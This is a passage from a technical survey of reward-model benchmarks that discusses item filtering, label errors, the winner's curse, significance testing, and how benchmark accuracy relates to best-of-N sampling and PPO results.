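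Ties could account for the whole gap. If Claude always gave the chosen Factuality response its highest rating, but gave one rejected response the same rating on 53% of the items, it would score 73.3%. Claude probably also reversed the order on some items, for instance by rating a better-written but slightly less accurate response above the chosen one.

The filter may have raised Claude's score even though that score is well below 100%, since Claude might have scored much lower on the unfiltered items. Related models might have benefited too. Claude Opus 4 scores 82.7% on Factuality, 7 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its average over all six domains is 3 points lower than Gemini's. Overlapping errors within the Claude family could produce this pattern, but so could better factual knowledge. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to check the discarded items' labels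 by hand and then test both models on those items.

### When a filtered score is the right measure

Some questions concern only a model's successes or only its misses. For instance, a developer may want to know how often a reward model reverses a correct verdict when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. This can be measured only on pairs that the model got right before the change.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measured such reversals. The researchers took pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly and searched for paraphrases of the responses that would reverse the ranking. Here are the results for two reward models on a test of harmlessness and a test of truthfulness.

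| Reward model | Test | Pairs ranked correctly at first | Share of these reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Anthropic HH | 61.9% | 41.0% |
| Beaver-7B | Anthropic HH | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Beaver-7B | TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 60.0% |

The share of reversals is hard to interpret without the initial accuracy, because it covers only the pairs a model first judged correctly. On TruthfulQA, Beaver-7B looks slightly more stable than the Skywork model, but its share is based on about 155 pairs and the Skywork model's on about 306. The verdicts in one set may be easier to reverse than those in the other. Both models also did worse than guessing on this test before any rewording, so the pairs they judged correctly are an unusual selection.

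The same study tests methods for making reward models more stable. For these tests, the researchers kept only pairs that the unmodified model judged correctly before the rewording and incorrectly after it, so that model scores 100% before and 0% after. A method therefore cannot raise the first score or lower the second. These scores can be used to compare the methods with one another, but not to determine whether a method makes the reward model more accurate overall. For that, the researchers also report scores on RewardBench 2, which they did not filter in this way.

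A reversal rate also leaves out wrong verdicts that become right. *reWordBench* (2025), a version of the first RewardBench with altered inputs, instead reports the drop in accuracy over all the pairs to which an alteration applies. Accuracy can rise even when many correct verdicts become wrong. Suppose the 1,000-prompt table at the start of this section showed a single reward model before and after a change in wording. Its accuracy would have risen from 70% to 75%, although 14.3% of its correct verdicts had become wrong. A developer needs the change in accuracy to judge average quality and the reversal rate to judge consistency. For a judge whose answers vary randomly between runs, the developer would also have to repeat the test without changing the wording, since some correct verdicts would become wrong anyway, as 24.3% did in the example with the 90% and 50% prompts.

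Another legitimate question is what training adds to a model. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a mathematics benchmark, *MATH-Beyond*, to find out whether reinforcement learning lets a language model solve problems that its base model could not. The benchmark tests language models, not reward models, but it uses the same four groups of items, and the researchers say openly that they keep only the failures.

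A series of filters reduced 53,682 candidate problems to 184. One filter removed problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B, a small reasoning model, solved within 16 attempts. Another kept a problem only if at least one of two much stronger models reproduced the official answer, which protects against wrong answer keys. The researchers then had 21 small models attempt each problem 1,024 times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The final benchmark has 181 problems that at least one model failed to solve, including 41 that none of the 11 base models solved. Each base model also has its own test set of the problems it failed.

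Mayilvahanan and colleagues define three measures that can be computed from the two-by-two table. Expansion is the share of all problems that only the trained model solves, or $c/N$. Shrinkage is the share that only the base model solves, or $b/N$. Preservation is the share of the base model's successes that the trained model keeps, or $a/(a+b)$. In the 1,000-prompt example, the three measures would be 15%, 10% and 85.7%. On a test set containing only problems the base model missed, $a$ and $b$ are zero, so expansion equals the trained model's entire score.

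| Base model | Trained model | Problems the base model failed | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 115 | 6 (5.2%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, version 1 | 115 | 9 (7.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, version 2 | 115 | 11 (9.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B | Skywork-OR1-7B | 99 | 21 (21.2%) |
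| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | 112 | 66 (58.9%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | 116 | 77 (66.4%) |

The first four trained models used reinforcement learning. The two Qwen3 models were trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, and they solved far more of the problems their base models had failed. Models with different base models were tested on different problems, so only the first three rows are directly comparable.

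Even 1,024 failures do not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, all 1,024 fail 36% of the time, and an unchanged base model would solve the problem in 64% of repeat tests with 1,024 attempts. Failing a smaller number of attempts is much weaker evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B failed every problem in the benchmark 16 times during filtering, but solved 82 of the 181 problems when given 1,024 attempts at each.

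Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to retest the base model before training to check that its score is still close to zero. This matters most for the smallest gains in the table, where chance could account for some of the 6 to 11 newly solved problems. The benchmark also cannot measure whether training made a model forget how to solve other problems, since it contains only problems the base model could not solve.

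## What filtering does to rankings and label errors, and how to keep a comparison fair

How much a filter helps or hurts a model depends on how much the model's errors overlap with the filter model's, which only experiments can measure. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran an early and thorough experiment in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used tests of language understanding, not reward models, but filtered and compared models in the same way.

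### An experiment with 18 filter models

Phang and colleagues took 18 language models and four datasets. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Each model in turn served as the filter model for AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples in rounds:

1. Train the filter model on a small part of the training data, then use its internal representation to turn every example into a list of numbers.
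2. Train many simple classifiers, each on a random subset of the training examples, to predict the label from those numbers.
3. For each example that a classifier was not trained on, record whether it predicts the label correctly.
4. Remove the examples that a large enough share of the classifiers get right.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining examples until a round removes very few.

Phang and colleagues adapted the algorithm so that it never trained a classifier on test examples. In most cases the first round alone removed more than half of the test examples.

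They then retrained all 18 models separately on the full training data and tested each on every filtered set. Stronger filter models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI examples. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores on the two commonsense tests fell less.

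The models' ranking changed depending on which model was the filter, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Models did especially badly when their own pretrained version was the filter. None of them rose in the ranking, and almost all fell several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall.

Phang and colleagues offer a second explanation for the unstable rankings. If a filter leaves mostly examples on which the models have to guess, the order depends largely on luck. Under the strong filters, the MNLI and SNLI scores were between about 35 and 45%, close enough that a few examples can move a model several places. Part of the ranking was fragile even before filtering, since the seven best models on the unfiltered MNLI set were within 1.7 points of each other.

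Later work on AI agents supports this explanation. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) ranked agents on selected tasks from eight benchmarks and compared the result with their ranking on all the tasks. The selection never used the tested agent's own results, so it could not single that agent out. The rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders are identical, averaged 0.91 for tasks with a pass rate of 30 to 70%, 0.82 for random tasks and 0.64 for the hardest tasks. A test made of the hardest items can therefore rank models badly even when the selection does not single out any of them.

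But noise does not explain the results of models tested on data they had been used to filter, because noise would have moved some of them up. Phang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool particular models. In the two rounds written against RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it.

### The same pattern in current models

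*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a similar effect with recent models. Ovcharov started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and aimed to remove those that a model can answer from the options alone. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of four options eight times, in random order and without the question, and dropped the items it got right at least five times. This left 8,128 items.

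The table shows how often some of the models picked the right option with the question hidden. Guessing would score 25%, and two models guessing independently would agree about 25% of the time.

| Model | Agreement with Haiku's guess | Accuracy on removed items | Accuracy on kept items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (filter model) | – | 80.0 | 20.4 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.9 | 66.5 | 24.4 | 42.1 |
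| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.3 | 73.0 | 32.0 | 41.0 |
| Nova Micro | 43.0 | 51.8 | 23.3 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 34.9 | 78.9 | 51.5 | 27.4 |

The filter model loses the most accuracy and falls below chance on the items it helped to select. Among the other models, those whose guesses resemble Haiku's tend to lose more, but the relationship is loose (a correlation of 0.58 across eleven models, excluding one that almost always picked the first option). GPT-5.6 still gets half of the kept items right without seeing the question. Ovcharov concludes that filtering against one model does not clean a test for a stronger one.

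Nobody seems to have repeated the ranking experiment with reward models. Agent-RewardBench comes closest, but Men and colleagues checked its difficulty levels only on models other than the three they had used for filtering. Their result therefore does not show how much a filter model loses compared with its competitors.

### Wrong labels among the misses

A model can miss an item because the item is hard or because the label is wrong. Phang and colleagues could examine this because five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test example. The stronger the filter model, the less the annotators agreed about the examples that remained. The examples removed in the first round had high agreement throughout. Low agreement makes a single "correct" answer less trustworthy, but it doesn't prove that the label is wrong, since an example can be ambiguous or easy to misread.

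A simple calculation shows why wrong labels accumulate. Suppose that 5% of the labels on 1,000 chosen-rejected pairs are wrong, and that a model picks the truly better response 90% of the time, whether or not the label is right. When the label is wrong, picking the better response is counted as an error.

| | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Total | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the label | 855 | 5 | 860 | 0.6% |
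| Model disagrees with the label | 95 | 45 | 140 | 32% |
| All pairs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |

If a benchmark contained only the pairs this model appears to get wrong, 32% of its labels would be wrong. A perfect reward model would score 68% on it, and a model that had learned the wrong labels could score higher.

With $\varepsilon$ for the share of wrong labels and $a$ for the model's true accuracy, the share of wrong labels among the apparent misses is

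$$\frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)(1-a)}.$$

The share of wrong labels among the pairs a filter model misses grows as the model improves. If 5% of all labels are wrong, the share is 11% for a model with 70% accuracy, 50% for one with 95% and 84% for one with 99%. Keeping only the pairs that several models miss raises it further. If three models each had 90% accuracy and made independent errors, 97% of the pairs that all three missed would have wrong labels. Real models find some of the same pairs hard, so the true figure would be lower.

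In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models, including six reward models, on four preference benchmarks and three multiple-choice tests. (Land also worked on RewardBench 2.) On 27 items, every model except the reward models disagreed with the label. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 to be a matter of taste, so none was merely hard. In one mislabelled item, the chosen response to a request for a Java program contains no code, while the rejected response contains a correct program.

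For the remaining items, they used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties. They fitted two curves to the models' results on every item. The first curve allows agreement with the label to rise towards 100% as models get stronger, and the second does not. If the second curve fits better, strong models tend to reject the label, and the item is flagged. This method flagged 874 items, about 5%. GPT-5.4 compared the arguments on both sides and classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the others.

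Flags were more common in RewardBench 2, covering 139 (10%) of the 1,373 items that Land and Bikel analysed. In the Precise Instruction Following subset, the rate was 21%. Some of the flagged labels are probably correct. The method also flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test written and checked by experts, where strong models may have chosen the same plausible wrong answer.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the published RewardBench 2 table, agrees with the label on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have optimized for them, but they could not inspect the data. The model's near-perfect Focus score is therefore weaker evidence of sound labels than it seemed. Land and Bikel flag 42 of 406 Focus items, and a model that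 tends to agree with doubtful labels would score well even if those labels were wrong.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, whose builders kept questions that strong models failed, has many label errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the benchmark's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. A revision could be to the question, the answer or the worked solution, so not all the revised items had wrong answers. Still, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been faulty. It is unclear how much of the error is due to the filter, because expert questions are also hard for people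 to check.

### What discarding the misses costs

The same table gives a good reason to use the opposite filter. If the builders discard the 140 pairs on which the model disagrees with the label, the share of wrong labels falls from 5% to 0.6%. For a team that cannot check every item by hand, that is a large improvement for little effort.

However, 95 of the 140 discarded pairs, or 68%, had correct labels and were merely hard for the filter model. With a filter model that is 70% accurate, the share would be 89%. A better reward model could have outscored the filter model on these pairs, so discarding them favors the filter model, as the two-by-two example showed.

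How much filtering improves the labels also depends on whether the filter model makes different mistakes from whoever supplied them. RewardBench 2's builders discarded Factuality items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with GPT-4o, yet Land and Bikel still flag 37 of 380 items. Both models may have made the same factual errors on some of these, and others may have a sound response among the rejected ones, which the check could miss.

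### The winner's curse

Chance affects which model comes first on a leaderboard, too. The winner is probably good, but it was probably also lucky, so its score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose we test ten reward models on 1,000 prompts, and each has a true accuracy of 75%. Each score has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 77.1% on average. Real models often fail on the same prompts, which makes the effect smaller.

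Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of this effect from the results on individual tasks. They rank the models on a random sample of the tasks and record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They average this gap over thousands of samples and scale it to the size of the benchmark to get the amount to subtract from the leader's score.

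Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test with 500 tasks, two of 173 models tie for first place at 79.2%, and the correction is 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction. Xu and colleagues tested the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The leader's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it.

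RewardBench 2 is not among the 14 benchmarks, but its top scores are probably somewhat too high for the same reason, particularly if a team trained many versions of a reward model and published the best one. Someone could calculate the correction from the public item-level results, but it would account only for luck in the choice of prompts, not for training on the test data.

The winner's curse also affects a team that picks the leaderboard's top model as its baseline, because that model's leaderboard score is likely to be inflated. If the team tests its own model on new prompts, it should run the baseline on those prompts too. Otherwise, the inflated score would make the new model look worse than it is.

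### Choosing the filter models

The most direct way to keep a filter fair is to filter with models that are outside the comparison and unrelated to the models in it. This can be difficult because many of the leading reward models Liu and colleagues compared share a base model or training data. Models from different developers can also make similar guesses. In Ovcharov's test, ten of the twelve other models agreed with Haiku's guess 42 to 53% of the time, about twice the rate expected from unrelated guesses.

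A large and varied pool of filter models reduces the risk that filtering will single out one model family. *RankLLM* (2026) analyses the results of 30 models on 35,550 questions. A single family accounted for more than 90% of the failures, weighted by model strength, on only 246 questions (0.7%), none of which were among the 1,000 hardest. However, a filter that keeps questions missed across such a pool will also collect wrong labels, because a wrong label makes good models from every family appear to fail.

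If a comparison has to include models from the same families as the filter models, the benchmark's builders can at least check whether those models gain an advantage. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused. This could raise the safety scores of those families. The paper therefore compares 15 models from the five families with three models from outside, and compares Claude Sonnet 4, which had been a filter model, with other Claude models. The check takes little work, but three outside models are a small control group, and they may differ in safety for reasons unrelated to the filter.

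### Separate runs and several sets of scores

If an LLM judge's answers vary between runs, one run should be used to select the items and a new run to score the judge. This removes only the part of the gap caused by regression to the mean, and it doesn't help with a trained reward model with fixed scores.

Sometimes the same results have to be used for both filtering and ranking. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) handles this by splitting the permitted error between the two steps. It first drops subjects on which almost all of 15 models perform equally well, then calculates a range of plausible ranks for each model from the remaining 30 subjects. It assigns 30% of the permitted error to filtering and 70% to ranking, which would be 1.5% and 3.5% with an overall error rate of 5%. The ranges become wider, and they apply only to the remaining subjects.

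Reporting scores on both the full and the filtered set, as Zheng and colleagues do for MedPRMBench, takes little extra work once the models have run on everything. If two models swap places, readers can see that the ranking depends on the filter, but they can't tell which order is right, since the full set may contain more wrong labels and the filtered set may be biased.

A lead that survives filtering with several unrelated models is more convincing than one that appears with a single filter. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares 14 difficulty filters with an unfiltered set of 500 items. Some of the narrow filters kept too few items to predict held-out results better than a trivial baseline, so a changed ranking under a narrow filter may be noise. Phang and colleagues suggest combining the verdicts of several filter models, which they expect to reduce the penalty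 on each model. This costs more, and the remaining examples would still have low annotator agreement, because that happened with every filter model.

### Rechecking items by hand

People can tell hard items from wrong labels, which a filter can't do if it only uses whether models answered correctly. In the example with 1,000 pairs, reviewers would read the 140 apparent misses, correct 45 labels and return all 140 pairs to the benchmark. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a review of 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. The researchers checked every question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answer keys. The other questions they checked were difficult, or depended on an image or another question that the models had not seen. Automatic removal would have discarded the difficult questions along with the errors.

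Reviewers who read only the misses will not find the five wrong labels that the model agreed with, so they should also read a random sample of the other pairs. They should not know which response the model preferred, as that could influence their judgment. Some items will remain undecided even after expert review, as 689 questions in *HLE-Verified* did.

### McNemar's test

Once the items are settled, McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the difference between two models. It uses only the discordant prompts, those that exactly one of the models gets right. If the models were equally good, each discordant prompt would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ prompts that only the baseline gets right and $c$ that only the new model gets right, the test statistic is

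$$z=\frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

In the two-by-two example, $b$ is 100 and $c$ is 150, so $z$ is 50/√250, or about 3.2. Two equally good models would produce a difference this large, in either direction, less than 0.2% of the time.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns against counting each run of the same prompt as a new observation. If each model repeated its answers exactly across ten runs, counting every run would raise $b$ to 1,000, $c$ to 1,500 and $z$ from 3.2 to 10, although the extra runs had added no information. Researchers should average the runs for each prompt and then use a paired test that accepts fractions.

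McNemar's test cannot correct for an unfair selection of prompts. If the team discards every prompt the baseline gets wrong, $b$ is still 100 but $c$ is zero, so $z$ is −10. This looks like overwhelming evidence that the baseline is better, even though the new model does better on the full set of prompts.

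## How well accuracy predicts results in use

Developers choose a reward model to get better responses, so a higher benchmark score is useful only if it correlates with better results in best-of-N sampling or RLHF. The evidence that it does is much stronger for best-of-N sampling than for RLHF.

### Best-of-N sampling

Malik and colleagues compared the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models with their results in best-of-16 sampling. They took prompts from seven common language model evaluations covering mathematics, coding, factual recall, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small language model trained only to imitate good answers, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Each reward model picked one of the 16, and the researchers graded that response as if it were the language model's only answer.

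The average benchmark score had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the average downstream score. Factuality was the domain that best predicted downstream results overall, and Math predicted results in mathematics and coding well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the seven downstream evaluations not directly testing those skills.

The correlation is this high partly because the sample includes some very bad reward models. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 reward models, with a correlation of 0.92. Three of these are the deliberately weak models trained on reversed preferences, and without them the correlation falls to 0.66. A developer choosing among decent reward models should expect a correlation closer to 0.66. For example, one model scores 66.7 on the benchmark and 50.0 in best-of-16 sampling, while another scores lower on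 the benchmark (60.0) but higher in sampling (53.6).

The researchers chose a weak generator because the three stronger ones they tried, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, produced too many correct answers among the 16 responses, leaving few incorrect ones for the reward models to reject. Suppose that each response is correct with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 50%, almost every prompt gets both correct and incorrect responses, and a perfect reward model raises accuracy by 50 points. If it is 95%, all 16 responses are correct on 44% of prompts, and a perfect reward model can add only five points.

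This choice makes sense for an experiment that compares reward models, but it means the 0.87 applies only to a generator that makes many mistakes. With the stronger generators, results on the seven evaluations stopped correlating with one another, so a benchmark could hardly have predicted them all. A developer with a strong language model should expect smaller gains from best-of-N sampling, and benchmark scores may predict those gains less well.

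There is also a theoretical reason for accuracy to matter in best-of-N sampling. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, because it picks the best response available regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. No such result holds for RLHF.

### Training with PPO

For the training experiment, Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm that keeps each policy update small. They ran it with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had also written the best-of-16 responses and averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations. The table shows eight of these reward models. In its second column, "Tulu" and "Skywork" are two collections of preference pairs. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu collection.

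| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
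| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The benchmark identifies very bad reward models. One that scores 6.1 made the policy much worse, and another that scores 42.0 raised the policy's score only to 56.4. Above that level, benchmark scores don't predict how well the policy does. Nine reward models built on Tulu and trained at least partly on Tulu data score between 49.8 and 68.7, but their policies all ended between 59.5 and 60.7.

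The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, produced almost no improvement. Without the three weak reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result across the remaining 14 is −0.72. The correlation is negative because the three models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest benchmark scores and the lowest PPO results, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

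Malik and colleagues attribute the pattern to two kinds of mismatch. First, training works poorly when the reward model and the policy come from different post-trained models. Even a difference in later training seems to be enough to cause this, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models all descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Second, training works poorly when the prompts used to train the reward model differ from those used in PPO, as with the reward models trained only on Skywork data.

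The evidence for the lineage effect is fairly direct. The reward models that score 67.9 and 72.9 were trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of epochs, and differed only in the model they started from. The policies trained with them scored 60.4 and 54.5, respectively. The researchers repeated the policy training with a weaker KL penalty for the mismatched reward models, and the gap remained.

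The reason lineage matters is less clear. The reward model that scores 72.9 had the highest best-of-16 result of all 17, on responses from the same model that PPO started with, so it could pick out that model's good responses. The problem must lie in how its scores steer training, or in how it scores the new kinds of responses that appear as the policy changes.

The narrow range among the nine matched reward models could mean that they are equally good for training, or that the policy could not improve much further with these prompts. A model from the Tulu 3 project that learned from the same preference data by another method scores 60.3, which makes a ceiling plausible. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate version of each policy, so a reward model that first improved its policy and later damaged it would still look good. They used only one starting policy and only reward models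 that split text into tokens the same way as that policy, which ruled out families such as Qwen.

Relying on other benchmarks would have led to the same mistake. The reward model that led to the 54.5 result scores 88.9% on the first RewardBench, while the one that led to the best policy, at 60.7, scores 76.2%. The first model also scores higher on both parts of PPE and on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and style. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

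### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had already questioned the link between accuracy and training results in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, using simulated preferences. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true judge of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs.

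For each pair, they optimized a policy for the substitute's scores, measured the improvement according to the true judge, and divided it by the improvement from optimizing for the true judge directly. If optimizing for the true judge adds 2 points of quality and optimizing for the substitute adds 1.5, the result is 0.75.

Accuracy on items from the first RewardBench predicted results in use moderately well. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

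The researchers then changed the test items to see what would improve the prediction. Using responses from the policy's own starting model did not reliably help, since the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-N sampling and rose to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the responses mattered more. The most useful pairs set a middling response against a poor one for best-of-N sampling, and a very good response against a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO shifts the policy further, producing more high-quality responses that the reward model must tell apart.

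Adding responses to each prompt helped a little, which gives some support to benchmarks with several rejected responses. When Wen and colleagues went from two responses per prompt to five, the correlation between accuracy and results rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO, but both gains are within the experiment's margin of error. When the total number of responses was fixed, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. With a fixed budget for human comparisons, extra responses helped for best-of-N sampling but not noticeably for PPO.

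Accuracy also predicted the results of best-of-N sampling better when the test prompts matched the later use. Accuracy on mathematics items correlated with results in mathematics at 0.61, but accuracy on code items did so at only 0.24. For PPO, even accuracy on mathematics items hardly predicted results in mathematics, with a correlation of 0.15.

### Over-optimization

Equally accurate reward models give different results partly because of over-optimization. Stronger selection or training for high scores yields more responses that score well only because of the reward model's errors.

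In the simplest case, a reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise that has nothing to do with quality. If quality has variance $\sigma_q^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_z^2$, both normally distributed, then each extra point of score brings on average

$$s=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

extra points of quality. Wen and colleagues calculate numerically how $s$ depends on pairwise accuracy $a$, but there is also an exact formula:

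$$s=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

An extra point of score raises quality by 0.10 points at 60% accuracy, 0.50 points at 75% and 0.90 points at 90%. In this model, quality never falls, however strongly the system selects for the score, and two reward models with the same accuracy over-optimize to the same extent.

The experiments did not always match this account. When one of the ten models served as the true judge, quality hardly fell as the number of candidates grew. When another did, quality clearly fell for almost every substitute, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Such a decline suggests systematic errors, in which certain kinds of bad responses get especially high scores. Pairwise accuracy counts these errors like any others, but selecting responses for high scores makes them far more common.

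In PPE, Frick and colleagues let reward models choose among up to 32 responses. On a set of programming problems, many of the models chose a correct program less often as the number of candidates grew. One of the models, InternLM2-7B-Reward, has a pairwise accuracy of only 44% on those problems. It tends to score wrong programs higher than correct ones, so having more candidates makes it more likely to choose a wrong one.

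Kim and colleagues showed in their mathematics experiments that accuracy can still predict over-optimization if the test suits the purpose. The weak predictions in other studies may therefore be partly due to the test items rather than to accuracy as a measure.

### Moderately accurate reward models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies trained with moderately accurate reward models performed better than those trained with the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate sets of reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied accuracy by training the reward models for different lengths of time, which produced accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, for example.

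For all three qualities and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy. The researchers suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting. During training, the reward models that produced the best policies gave higher scores than the most accurate ones. Their scores were also more varied for relevance but less varied for factuality.

The word "paradox" overstates the result. The three other reward models that graded the finished policies were only 70 to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models in the experiment. A policy could therefore win because the graders overrated its responses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they also used only one dataset and one reward model design. The study shows that the most accurate reward model in a group may not give the best measured result, but it is poor evidence that developers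 should aim for moderate accuracy.

### A test with human votes

Frick and colleagues asked people, rather than reward models, to judge the trained policies. They chose nine popular reward models, most of them near the top of the first RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, each reward model's highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one.

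The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one on each set of pairs. DPO trains a policy on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy does not generate new responses for the reward model to score. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting models without knowing which was which and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

The choice of reward model made a real difference to the policies' ratings. Of the nine policies, the one trained with Athene-RM-70B had the highest rating, 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Four were rated slightly below the untrained model, at 1172 to 1176, but these differences are within the margin of error.

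Accuracy on human preferences predicted the ratings best of all the measures that Frick and colleagues tried, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on correctness predicted them less well, and measures of how well a reward model ranks whole language models had almost no correlation with them. A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts was a better predictor than its average score, possibly because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. Scores on the first RewardBench had a negative correlation with the ratings.

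With nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation is probably also somewhat too high, because it is the best of many combinations of measures and prompt categories. Both the accuracy test and the final ratings used votes from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model that favors the same style as those voters would do well on both. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with human-preference measures fell slightly.

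This experiment is nevertheless good evidence against giving up on accuracy. Accuracy on one set of pairs was the best available predictor of results, although on another set higher accuracy went with worse results. The experiment is weaker evidence about PPO, because DPO with fixed pairs gives a policy fewer chances to exploit a reward model's errors. The experiment also uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether the size of the gaps between them matters.

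### Reward variance

In PPO and similar algorithms, the size of the gaps between scores does matter. These algorithms make a response more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt, and the further above average it scores, the larger the adjustment. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly.

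Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward model $r$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

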